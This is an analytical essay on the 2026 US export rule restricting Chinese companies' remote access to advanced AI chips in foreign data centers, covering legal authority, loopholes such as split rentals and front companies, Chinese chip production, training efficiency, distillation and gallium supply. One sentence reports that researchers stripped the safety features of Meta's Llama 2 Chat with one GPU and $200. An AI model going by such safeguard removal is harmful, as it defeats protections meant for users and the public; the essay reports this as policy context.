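The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its remote-access rule, section 744.24 of the export regulations, without waiting for the Senate. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text and directed BIS to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale reads this as evidence that government agencies disagreed about whether to have the rule.

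The rule requires a license to export an advanced AI chip, or to pass it on abroad, if the seller knows that the chip is going to a data center that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. TPP is export law's measure of a chip's speed, and the threshold applies to the combined TPP of all the controlled chips that the covered companies can use. The rule applies in every foreign country and covers other designers' accelerators as well as Nvidia's. It also applies to American-owned data centers abroad, which are exempt from the separate license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. BIS decides on applications case by case.

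Suppose a Japanese cloud provider orders the 100,000 B200s. A sale to a Japanese company usually needs no license, but the seller needs one if the provider is going to rent 334 of those GPUs to a Chinese company. Read literally, the requirement covers the whole shipment, because it depends on what the data center does and not on which chips the Chinese company uses. The provider would risk its supply of 100,000 GPUs to rent out a third of 1 percent of them, so many providers will presumably turn such customers away.

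Other providers may try to serve covered companies from a separate site. BIS anticipated this by counting the access that these companies get across "linked data centers", which are sites connected so that they can share resources, balance work and copy data as if they were one. An internet connection can be enough to link them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves covered companies from the rest. This would reduce the flexibility that makes a large cloud efficient.

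### What 12 million TPP can do

The National Law Review converted the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | Number needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 5 |

The order for 100,000 B200s is 300 times the threshold. With the same assumptions as before, 334 of them could perform the following number of operations in 90 days:

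334 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a fortieth of 10²⁶. A covered company that stayed just below the threshold would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, and the model would be out of date by then.

A company with 757 H100s could reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold Anthropic recommends for large developers, in a little over a year, or in about six months with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the final training of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.8 million GPU hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. A company with 757 of either chip could repeat that run in about five months without exceeding the limit. WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low". It is low for a cloud provider, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice as much computing power each year without a license, but a company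 with good training methods could still do serious work within it.

The threshold applies to how much computing power a customer can use at one time, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 B200s for a single day exceeds the limit, while one that rents 300 for a year stays under it and gets about 110 times as much computing done. A limit on total operations would better reflect what a company can train, but at the time of sale a seller can only ask how many chips the customer will get.

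The 334 rented GPUs fill 42 servers and draw about 0.6 megawatts, roughly a seventeenth of the power draw that BIS told sellers to look for in 2025. The electricity company wouldn't notice them inside a large data center, and satellite images wouldn't show them, so BIS has to rely on what the provider knows about its customers.

### Learning who the customer's customers are

Before the Japanese provider can get its B200s, the server maker needs enough information to show BIS that the provider checks whether anyone in Macau or an arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. BIS added the check on control because Chinese companies might otherwise avoid the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary. Checking ownership and control goes further than the license requirement, which depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.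 A Singaporean company with a large Chinese shareholder may not be a covered company, but the provider still has to check who owns and controls it.

If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the law now presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use. The seller has to resolve its doubts or get a license before shipping anything. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle a provider to the information it now needs. The provider may have to renegotiate with its customers, some of whom will then have to renegotiate with their own customers.

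The presumption works well when a provider discloses nothing, but much less well when it lies convincingly. If the provider hands over a complete customer list with a Chinese company hidden behind a respectable front company, the server maker has probably done its duty, and someone still has to discover that the provider is breaking the law.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists data center lenders among those the rule may affect. A lender whose loan depends on rent from a Chinese customer could lose that income if BIS refuses a license.

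### Chips that are already installed

The new rule also treats a change of use as a transfer, even if the server stays in the same building with the same owner. If the Japanese provider switches its GPUs from a drug company to a Chinese AI developer, it needs a license once the developer's access passes the threshold. The rule applies even to an owner that had no part in the original import, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

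A seller that ships without a license must therefore warn the buyer that it may need one later. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the notice, which must also say that the company changing the use has to apply for the license. A buyer that has received the notice, such as a data center operator in Japan, will find it hard to claim that it did not know about the rule.

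A company also cannot avoid the rule by building Nvidia's GPUs into a mostly foreign machine. US export law often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but BIS has ruled out that exemption for prohibited data center uses.

Providers that served covered companies before the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, a period of 90 days, to get a license. A provider that applies in time could still have to stop if BIS hasn't decided by then. The deadline applies to providers of a "significant volume" of computing power, which BIS doesn't define. WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold. It also points out that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition these licenses would lift. The stated penalty for continuing without a license is "future export restrictions", a strong threat to a provider that plans to keep buying chips.

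### The exception for recommender systems

A provider doesn't need a license to supply computing power that covered companies use only for commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products and content. BIS says these systems don't pose the same national security threat. The provider must report the arrangement to BIS, and the exception doesn't cover systems that include generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

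ByteDance could therefore rent thousands of B200s abroad to choose which videos TikTok shows next, but not to make videos. The same GPUs can do both. A week of recommender training produces the same bill as a week of language-model training, so to tell them apart the provider would need technical data on how the chips are working, or would have to rely on what the customer says. A company could also have a legitimate reason to combine the two kinds of software, such as having a language model read product reviews before the products are ranked, but it would then lose the exception.

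### An intermediary, a split rental and a US data center

The easiest way to disguise a rental is to use an intermediary. For example, an independent company in Singapore might rent 10,000 B200s in Japan and use them to train a model for a developer in Beijing that never logs in. BIS says in its introduction to the rule that the license requirement covers this arrangement, because the computing power is "for" a covered company. BIS applies the same reasoning to a customer that only helps train a model for a covered company, or that provides a model to one.

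The wording, then, still applies when a covered company uses an intermediary. To comply, however, the Japanese provider would have to learn what its customer was training and for whom, and the customer has good reason not to say. The wording could also cover much more than front companies. For example, a European developer that rents computing power in Japan and sells a model to one Chinese bank is also providing a model to a covered company. Its cloud provider would have to decide how much of the developer's computing power counts as "for" the bank.

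A rental split among several providers is harder for BIS to deal with. A covered company could rent 333 B200s, one below the limit, from each of 43 unconnected providers. It would then have the 14,300 GPUs needed to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, but each provider would see only a customer below the limit. To assemble all 100,000 GPUs this way, the company would need 301 providers, more than it could plausibly find.

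As with any split rental, the 43 pieces would suit separate experiments better than training a single model. If the company connected them to train one model, they would arguably become linked data centers, and the total would count. But each provider would have to know about the others to realize this.

Several covered companies may also rent from the same provider. If three unrelated Chinese companies each use 200 B200s in one data center, each has access to 7.2 million TPP, but together they have 21.6 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule doesn't make clear whether the provider must combine their totals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses "companies" in one part of its text and "an entity" in another. A careful provider will combine the totals until BIS clarifies the rule.

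The largest gap is in the United States. The rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, and chips in American data centers haven't been exported. The National Law Review concludes that the rule's text doesn't extend to computing power rented from those data centers. A Chinese company could rent the full 100,000 B200s from an American data center that had them available, without anyone needing a license under this section.

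The US government has more power over a data center in Texas than over one in Malaysia. It can demand the provider's records, and its officials can visit the site, so nobody can quietly ship the servers to China. But a Chinese company would get the same computing power in either place. The customer-identification proposal of 2024 would have helped because it covered American providers' foreign customers. The House bill might go further, since Congress has described it as a power to restrict foreign adversaries' remote access to the technology in general. For now, the rule gives covered companies a reason to move their rentals from Southeast Asia to the United States.

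Section 744.24 also applies only to work for covered companies. A French or American developer working for anyone else could rent all 100,000 B200s in Japan for a training run of any size without triggering the rule. Regulating large training runs in general would require a different law.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The legal dispute is about whether Congress has given BIS the authority to regulate a service. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to restrict remote access, but it then issued the rule without them. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

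BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls." This argument is strongest for new shipments, because a seller of B200s exports something physical, and BIS has long required licenses for goods that wouldn't otherwise need them when the exporter knows about a dangerous use. The argument is weaker for chips that a provider already owns. If the provider only gives a new customer a password, BIS has to call this a transfer of the chip, although its advice since 2009 implies that the customer has received no goods. That advice still applies to ordinary cloud computing that doesn't involve large numbers of advanced AI chips.

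Courts may not settle the question soon. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the law companies normally use to challenge regulations, so the rule might be tested in court only when BIS tries to punish someone for breaking it. A provider that depends on Nvidia for its next shipment may decide that winning in court isn't worth the risk of losing its supply. BIS could then get most of the compliance it wants even if part of the rule is legally weak.

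### Rentals that BIS now says were already illegal

BIS also announced that many past rentals had broken the law. The October 2023 rule requires a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" that is a covered company. BIS now says this always included a covered company that remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power, though most readers had taken it to mean only a company that received the chips. BIS advises companies that violated the requirement to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight.

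The older test looks at a customer's share of the data center, so it can give a different answer from the new threshold:

| B200s in the data center | B200s that a covered company uses | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 400 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| 100,000 | 334 | Yes | No |

A small data center can therefore need a license even when it is below the new threshold. A company using 49,000 of the 100,000 B200s in a large data center would have passed the older test.

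Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and the history supports that view. The 2023 rule didn't expressly mention rented computing power, and the 2009 and 2014 advice suggested the opposite of what BIS now claims. Lawler argued that his bill was needed because existing controls didn't apply to remote access, and BIS backed the bill. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* notes that in January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips, the B200's category, out of the section that BIS is now interpreting. A company accused over a later shipment could dispute which wording applied.

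BIS has an argument, because "for an entity" can naturally mean "on behalf of an entity". When a provider builds a data center mainly to serve one Chinese company, its chip purchases look a lot like purchases for that company. The argument is much less convincing when a provider bought chips for general use and one Chinese customer later grew to 51 percent.

### Nvidia, the providers and the supporters

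Nvidia had adopted a similar 50 percent test before BIS published the rule. In early November 2026 it told data center operators that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Nvidia's policy would let a data center with 100,000 B200s rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, which is 147 times the new threshold.

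Jensen Huang has personally lobbied Trump to loosen restrictions on selling chips to China, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Nvidia also gains sales from Chinese demand for rented GPUs, because data centers buy its chips to rent out. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell to other buyers, so the rule probably costs it less than it costs the providers that built their business around Chinese customers. Megaspeed, the Singapore provider under investigation, says its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

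Law firms that advise providers mostly object to the uncertainty. Providers can plan around a strict limit, but planning is harder when they don't know whose access counts toward the threshold or whether BIS will grant a license by February. Companies can send BIS comments until January 19, 2027, but must comply in the meantime.

Supporters believe the older controls make little sense without this one. If a Chinese developer can train on B200s in Malaysia, keeping the same GPUs out of Shanghai mainly raises the developer's costs. BIS says a company with this much computing power could develop models that help with weapons, cyberattacks or disinformation. China's foreign ministry called the rule "a typical example of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised to protect Chinese interests. The supporters' case for consistency is strong, but it applies equally to the American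 data centers that the rule leaves out.

### Work that only the regulator can do

Sellers now have to investigate data centers before shipping to them, and providers have to know who owns their customers and how many chips each customer can use. In Heim and colleagues' terms, BIS has made foreign providers record keepers and, when they must refuse a customer, enforcers. BIS also expects some verification, since providers have to find out whether a customer is training a model for someone else, but the rule gives them no new way to see inside the customer's work.

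The rule sets no upper limit, so its effect will depend on which license applications BIS approves. A covered company could legally use thousands of GPUs if BIS approves most applications, but 12 million TPP becomes a ceiling if it refuses nearly all of them. Commerce officials will run a system that Treasury and the National Security Council designed, after Commerce and Treasury argued publicly about how quickly Commerce had acted on Megaspeed.

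BIS can also use information that a private company doesn't have. If an intelligence agency discovers that a Singaporean customer is a front, BIS can send a provider or server maker a letter saying that it needs a license for that customer, and the company can't then claim that it didn't know. For countries that tolerate evasion, BIS has said it will consider import restrictions, tighter licensing and a ban on exports to particular companies. But it needs those governments' help to inspect a foreign data center, so it can't threaten them too freely.

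Finding a split rental is also the regulator's job. Each of the 43 providers in the earlier example could keep accurate and complete records showing one Chinese customer with 333 B200s and no need for a license. Sellers must produce these records if BIS asks, but BIS would first have to suspect something, and then ask enough of the 43 to notice that the customer was the same.

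## How much control the concentration gives, and how long it may last

BIS can threaten a cloud provider in Japan because the provider can't get B200s, or comparable chips in large numbers, without American permission. The threat weakens if China can supply good accelerators, or if developers learn to do the same work with far fewer.

### The case for governing through chips

Sastry and colleagues set out the general argument in 2024. Computing power, they wrote, has four properties that make it easier to govern than the data, algorithms and people that also go into an AI model:

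- **Detectability.** A large training run needs thousands of chips, a big building and a lot of electricity.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two people can't use the same capacity at once. Anyone can copy a published algorithm. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed.
- **Quantifiability.** A regulator can count chips and look up their speed, but can't measure a research team's talent that way.
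- **Concentrated supply.** A few companies control several of the steps, and new ones can't enter quickly.

A government can use these properties to see who can train large models, for instance through an international chip registry or reports from cloud providers. It can influence who gets computing power by subsidizing some users or slowing everyone down. It can also enforce rules by cutting off a developer that breaks them.

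Sastry and colleagues also describe building enforcement into the hardware. Each chip could be limited to exchanging data quickly with a set number of others, which would prevent anyone from assembling a large cluster. Or chips could require approval from several parties before starting a large training run, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. They call these ideas highly speculative, and nobody has shown that the mechanisms would withstand an attack.

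The argument for controlling hardware is stronger before a model exists than afterward. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 14,300 B200s, but a copy of the finished model can run on a small fraction of that hardware. If someone steals the model or publishes it, a regulator would have to look for a few servers among millions.

### The reservations in the same paper

Sastry and colleagues warn that a government with authority over computing power could use it to suppress dissent or protect favored companies, and that reports on training runs could leak trade secrets. They would therefore limit controls to industrial-scale computing, and to harms too large for anyone to compensate afterward. That would leave most of the chip industry unaffected, since AI chips for data centers were about one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022. They also want regulators to review every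 threshold at least once a year.

Some dangerous models may need very little computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. A Chinese company can rent up to 333 B200s from a foreign data center without triggering the new US limit, enough to do that much work in about four days. Changing an existing model can take even less. Researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Chip controls can't prevent work on this scale, and Sastry and colleagues say other policies have to deal with it.

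They expected chip controls on large models to weaken too, as methods improved and restricted countries built their own supply chains. There is now enough evidence to roughly estimate both trends.

### How many accelerators China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer, will produce about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's are also much slower. Its newest, the Ascend 950, has a total processing performance of about 8,000, so matching the order for 100,000 B200s would take 450,000 of them. Huawei's output for the year equals about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's equals 23 million. That puts Huawei's output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and Epoch AI puts the upper end of its range at 6 percent.

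Most of Huawei's production also depends on memory that it can't easily replace or that isn't very good:

| Huawei chips, 2026 | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled before the controls |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the US controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM have about half the computing power of the B200 order. Even 240,000 may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping its own without naming a source.

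Processor wafers are a smaller problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put the advanced capacity of SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's dies, at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Millions of Ascend dies a month would need at most 20,000 of those wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC is aiming for 100,000 a month within two years and half a million by 2030. But a far smaller share of SMIC's dies work than of TSMC's, and its densest process fits half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin.

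China's memory makers are expanding quickly. CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis projects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's model shows why this doesn't close the gap. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, the difference between the two companies would be:

gap in computing power = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte

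| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Huawei gets much more memory by 2028, but Nvidia's processors improve so much that each gigabyte supports nine times as much calculation. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied to it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei produces 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

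These comparisons understate Huawei's capacity to answer users' questions, which often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it calculates. By that measure, Huawei would reach about 3 percent of Nvidia's 2028 output instead of 1 percent. Huawei also connects far more chips into one system, up to 8,192 compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. But its software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a run. DeepSeek has since optimized its V4 model to run on Ascend, which is easier than training a model on it.

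### Replacing ASML's machines

SMIC's lower density comes mainly from its lack of EUV machines. A team in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, partly by taking apart older ASML equipment. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* cites Reuters reporting that the prototype produced EUV light but hadn't made a working chip. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

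In October 2026, a separate Chinese startup, Langdao Silex, showed a light source that it rates at 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company needs another three to five years to commercialize the technology. ASML had about 10 watts in demonstration machines in 2007 and reached 250 watts, enough for commercial production, in 2018 and 2019. Chinese engineers know which approach works and can hire people who have done it before, so they may need less than the 11 years ASML took. But Langdao apparently measures its power where the light is created, before the mirrors absorb some of it, so comparing the wattages may understate how far behind it is.

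Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, thinks China could build a single working EUV system but is unlikely to have one fit for mass production within the next decade, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*. The mirrors, masks and chemicals all have to work together, and Nikon and Canon failed at this even with full access to world markets.

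China is doing better with the previous generation of lithography. A state-owned company in Shanghai planned to make about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. These machines still need testing and don't match ASML's. They matter mostly because they could keep SMIC running if Western governments stopped ASML from servicing the machines SMIC already has.

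Huawei also plans to avoid EUV by stacking two layers of processor circuits, which would fit more transistors into the same area without shrinking them. China can legally import most of the machines that join the layers. Huawei is starting with phone chips because an accelerator's dies are larger, hotter and much more likely to contain a defect. It doesn't plan to use the method in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors in 2028, on a far denser process. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

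### Needing fewer chips every year

Better training methods reduce the number of chips that a given capability requires:

chips needed after t years = chips needed now ÷ (annual gain)ᵗ

Estimates of the annual efficiency gain vary widely. For language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year, according to one estimate cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. A more direct method in the same paper gave a median of tenfold, but the results ranged from 2 to 400, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable.

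The table applies these rates to a model that takes 14,300 B200s and 90 days to train today.

| Annual gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times | 5,300 | 2,000 | 730 |
| 6 times | 2,400 | 400 | 66 |
| 10 times | 1,430 | 143 | 14 |

If the computing power needed for the job fell sixfold a year, the job would fit below the US rental limit of 334 B200s in just over two years; if it fell 2.7-fold a year, that would take almost four. The price of the same computing power also falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A regulator who wants to detect training to a fixed level of capability therefore has to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips.

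Sastry and colleagues reply that the companies with the most chips use the better methods too. If more computing power still produces better models, those companies stay ahead, and there are few enough of them to regulate. The length of their lead depends on the same rate:

lead in years ≈ log(ratio of computing power) ÷ log(annual gain)

Nvidia currently produces 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. A developer with that advantage could train models that its rival would need 1.8 years to match through efficiency gains alone if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or 3.2 years if it improves 2.7-fold. This assumes that both sides learn new methods at the same time and that the rival gets no more chips. Chinese developers can rent chips abroad and use the Nvidia chips they already own, so their actual delay is probably shorter. But a developer with more chips can run more experiments,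 which may help it find better methods first.

The reply works for a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead, but it is much weaker if the concern is a specific danger, such as a model that can help design a pathogen. Such a model is just as dangerous when the tenth developer builds it, even if the leading company has a far better one. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ operations, so even some leading models need less computing power than regulators had assumed.

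### Chips that are already installed

Controls on sales don't take back chips that customers already have. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Chinese companies had just over 5 percent of that, or the equivalent of about one million H100s, which is more than Huawei will make in 2026. If all those chips were used for training at the usual 40 percent utilization, they could complete about 30 runs of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The chips are spread across many companies and sites, but a tenth of them could still complete three such runs in that time.

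US export controls therefore can't prevent Chinese companies from training models of that size. The US government also has little way of knowing whether they are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without something like know-your-customer checks, officials can't tell how the chips in China are being used or how buyers get around the existing rules.

Old chips lose importance quickly, though. Nvidia's expected 2026 output of 23 million H100-equivalents is more than the world's total installed AI computing power at the end of 2025. A rule covering only chips made from January 2026 would have applied to more than half of the world's AI computing power within about a year, if buyers installed the chips promptly. China's share had already been falling as other countries bought more. The same growth would help a government that wanted location checks or other safeguards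 in new chips, because it wouldn't have to wait for the old ones to wear out.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation lets a developer benefit from chips it has never used. The developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the expensive experiments and training, and the developer's model gains some of the resulting abilities by learning from the answers.

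The copying itself takes very little computing power. A standard approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used × tokens

According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek's V4 uses about 37 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at a time. Training a model like that on ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of another model's answers would take about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations, or around two hours on 334 B200s. At $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost the developer $100,000.

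Chip controls don't stop this, because the answers travel over the internet as ordinary text. The company that runs the stronger model can do more, by checking who its customers are, limiting how much they use and looking for accounts that send suspiciously systematic questions. A customer can respond by spreading the questions over many accounts, just as a chip renter can split an order among many providers.

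Distillation requires a capable model to improve, and training that model takes far more chips than distillation does. It also requires a stronger model to copy, so a company that relies on distillation will usually trail the leaders, though perhaps closely. Serving millions of users takes a lot of computing power however the model was trained, although developers also use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models that are cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists distillation among the reasons the price of using a given level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year.

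### China's hold on gallium

Chipmaking also depends on materials from China. Akimitsu finds that China produced 99 percent of the world's 909 tonnes of primary gallium in 2025. China required export licenses for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. Data centers use gallium mainly in power-supply chips and in the lasers that send data through optical cables, while the B200's own circuits are silicon.

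Akimitsu uses a simple formula to show what kind of threat this is:

θ = p × x ÷ C

Here p is the price of an input, x is the amount used to make one unit of the product, and C is the product's total cost. The input's share of that cost is θ, so a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent.

Memory accounts for 45 percent of the $6,400 that a B200 costs to make, so the chip would cost 45 percent more to make if memory prices doubled. Suppose, for illustration, that each GPU and the equipment around it needed 64 cents' worth of gallium, equal to 0.01 percent of that $6,400. A tenfold rise in the price of gallium would add less than $6. But if the manufacturer couldn't get gallium at any price and had no substitute, it couldn't finish a product that sells for at least $30,000. Cheap inputs can therefore be more dangerous to lose than expensive ones, because their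 small share of costs makes the dependence easy to overlook.

China's position in gallium is easier to overcome than ASML's in lithography. Gallium occurs in bauxite, the ore of aluminum, and refineries can recover it while they process the ore. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium in it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived. Companies have announced new recovery projects in at least six countries since the 2023 restrictions. These projects need equipment at existing plants and some assurance that China won't cut prices to force them to close. A government could provide that assurance by guaranteeing a minimum price. Stockpiling should also be affordable, because the quantities are small.

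Tungsten, another input to chips, and rare earths would be harder to replace because their substitutes are poor. China produces 79 percent of the world's tungsten and processes 90 percent of its rare earths. It can hurt chipmakers everywhere by withholding materials, while the United States can hurt China's AI industry by withholding accelerators. Each has to expect retaliation, which limits how far either can go. Whenever one country uses its advantage, it also gives the other a reason to find new suppliers.

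### Do the controls help China or hold it back?

Critics of the chip controls argue that they push China to develop its own industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that the controls coincided with faster Chinese chip production, and that scarcity probably led Chinese developers to many of their more efficient methods. ASML's finance chief has said that the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would push China to build its own chipmaking tools, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. That prediction may be right, though ASML would lose sales if China built its own tools.

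Some of the evidence supports the critics. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that Chinese suppliers were set to dominate the country's AI server market as Nvidia retreated. A six-year national program produced the EUV prototype, and the United States had begun pressing the Netherlands to block sales of EUV machines in 2018, so the program probably started in response.

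But China also builds substitutes for things it can still buy. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, unveiled a machine for bonding stacked chips in March 2026, although export controls don't cover most imported bonding machines. Few of Nvidia's H200 chips seem to have reached China since the United States agreed to license them. Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* attributes this to customs disputes and American demands to monitor how buyers used the chips, and says Chinese authorities were telling companies to buy domestic products instead. So lifting the controls now probably wouldn't end China's drive for self-sufficiency.

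The controls currently cost American companies a modest amount of revenue. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China. In 2025 it had about 40 percent of China's $20.4 billion AI chip market, level with Huawei, according to Bernstein estimates in ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*. Jensen Huang has since said its share is zero. Bernstein thought Nvidia could have taken 30 to 35 percent in 2026 if H200 sales had gone ahead. If the market grew to about $33 billion, that share would be worth $10 billion to $12 billion, roughly what Nvidia's data center business now earns in nine or ten days. The loss will matter more if chips stop being scarce and Chinese developers have become used to Huawei's software.

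The case that the controls delay China is stronger, at least until 2028. In December 2025, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that Huawei would produce at most 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, even on generous assumptions. Epoch AI's later, more detailed estimate is almost the same. McGuire also calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own annual production could until 2028 or 2029. Those H200s would equal the computing power of 13 orders of 100,000 B200s, and more than three times that of Huawei's 2026 output.

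The controls probably make China try harder and slow its progress. So far they have delayed China much more than the extra effort has helped it. That could change in the 2030s if Chinese EUV machines or stacked processors work at scale. The United States would then face a competitor with its own supply chain and would have lost much of its ability to govern AI through chips, as Sastry and colleagues warned. The value of the delay depends on how governments use it, since the controls themselves don't make any model safer.

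### Concentration as a competition problem

Having few suppliers helps a regulator control chips, but it can raise prices for buyers. Economists have known since the 1950s that a chain of monopolies, each adding its own margin, charges more and produces less than a single company that owned the whole chain. Akimitsu applies this idea to AI. A B200 sells for at least four times what it costs Nvidia to make, and that cost already includes TSMC's margin. A company that controls an essential input can also withhold it from competitors.

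A high market share doesn't prove abuse, because a company can win customers by being better. TSMC charges less than its AI customers would pay. American antitrust authorities have little power over ASML, TSMC or the gallium producers, which are all in other countries. But they can review acquisitions by Nvidia and the big cloud providers, and investigate how these companies treat customers who also buy from rivals.

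If this produced more chip designers, BIS would have more companies to watch, though most of them would probably still depend on TSMC and the same memory makers.

### Figures that would favor each view

Several published or estimated figures could shift this debate over the next few years. The cutoffs below are judgments, set far enough from current forecasts that ordinary errors wouldn't push a figure past them.

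| Figure | Latest value | Would favor the controls | Would favor their critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | Under 4% in 2026 | Below 5% in 2028 | Above 15% in 2028 |
| HBM wafers started at CXMT each month | 30,000 projected for the end of 2026 | Under 60,000 at the end of 2028 | Over 150,000 at the end of 2028 |
| Chips from Chinese EUV machines | None reported | None sold by 2032 | Volume production by 2030 |
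| Annual gain in training efficiency | 2.7 to 10 times | Near 3 times | Near 10 times |
| Nvidia's share of the Chinese market if US licenses are easy to get | Zero | Stays near zero, because Beijing is keeping Nvidia out | Recovers to 30%, because the controls were costing sales |

Nvidia's margin and its 62.5 percent share of the computing power shipped are the figures to watch for the competition argument. If both fall as Google and Amazon sell more of their own chips, the market is correcting itself. If the margin stays near 75 percent after the shortage ends, scarcity can't explain it, and antitrust authorities would have a better case.

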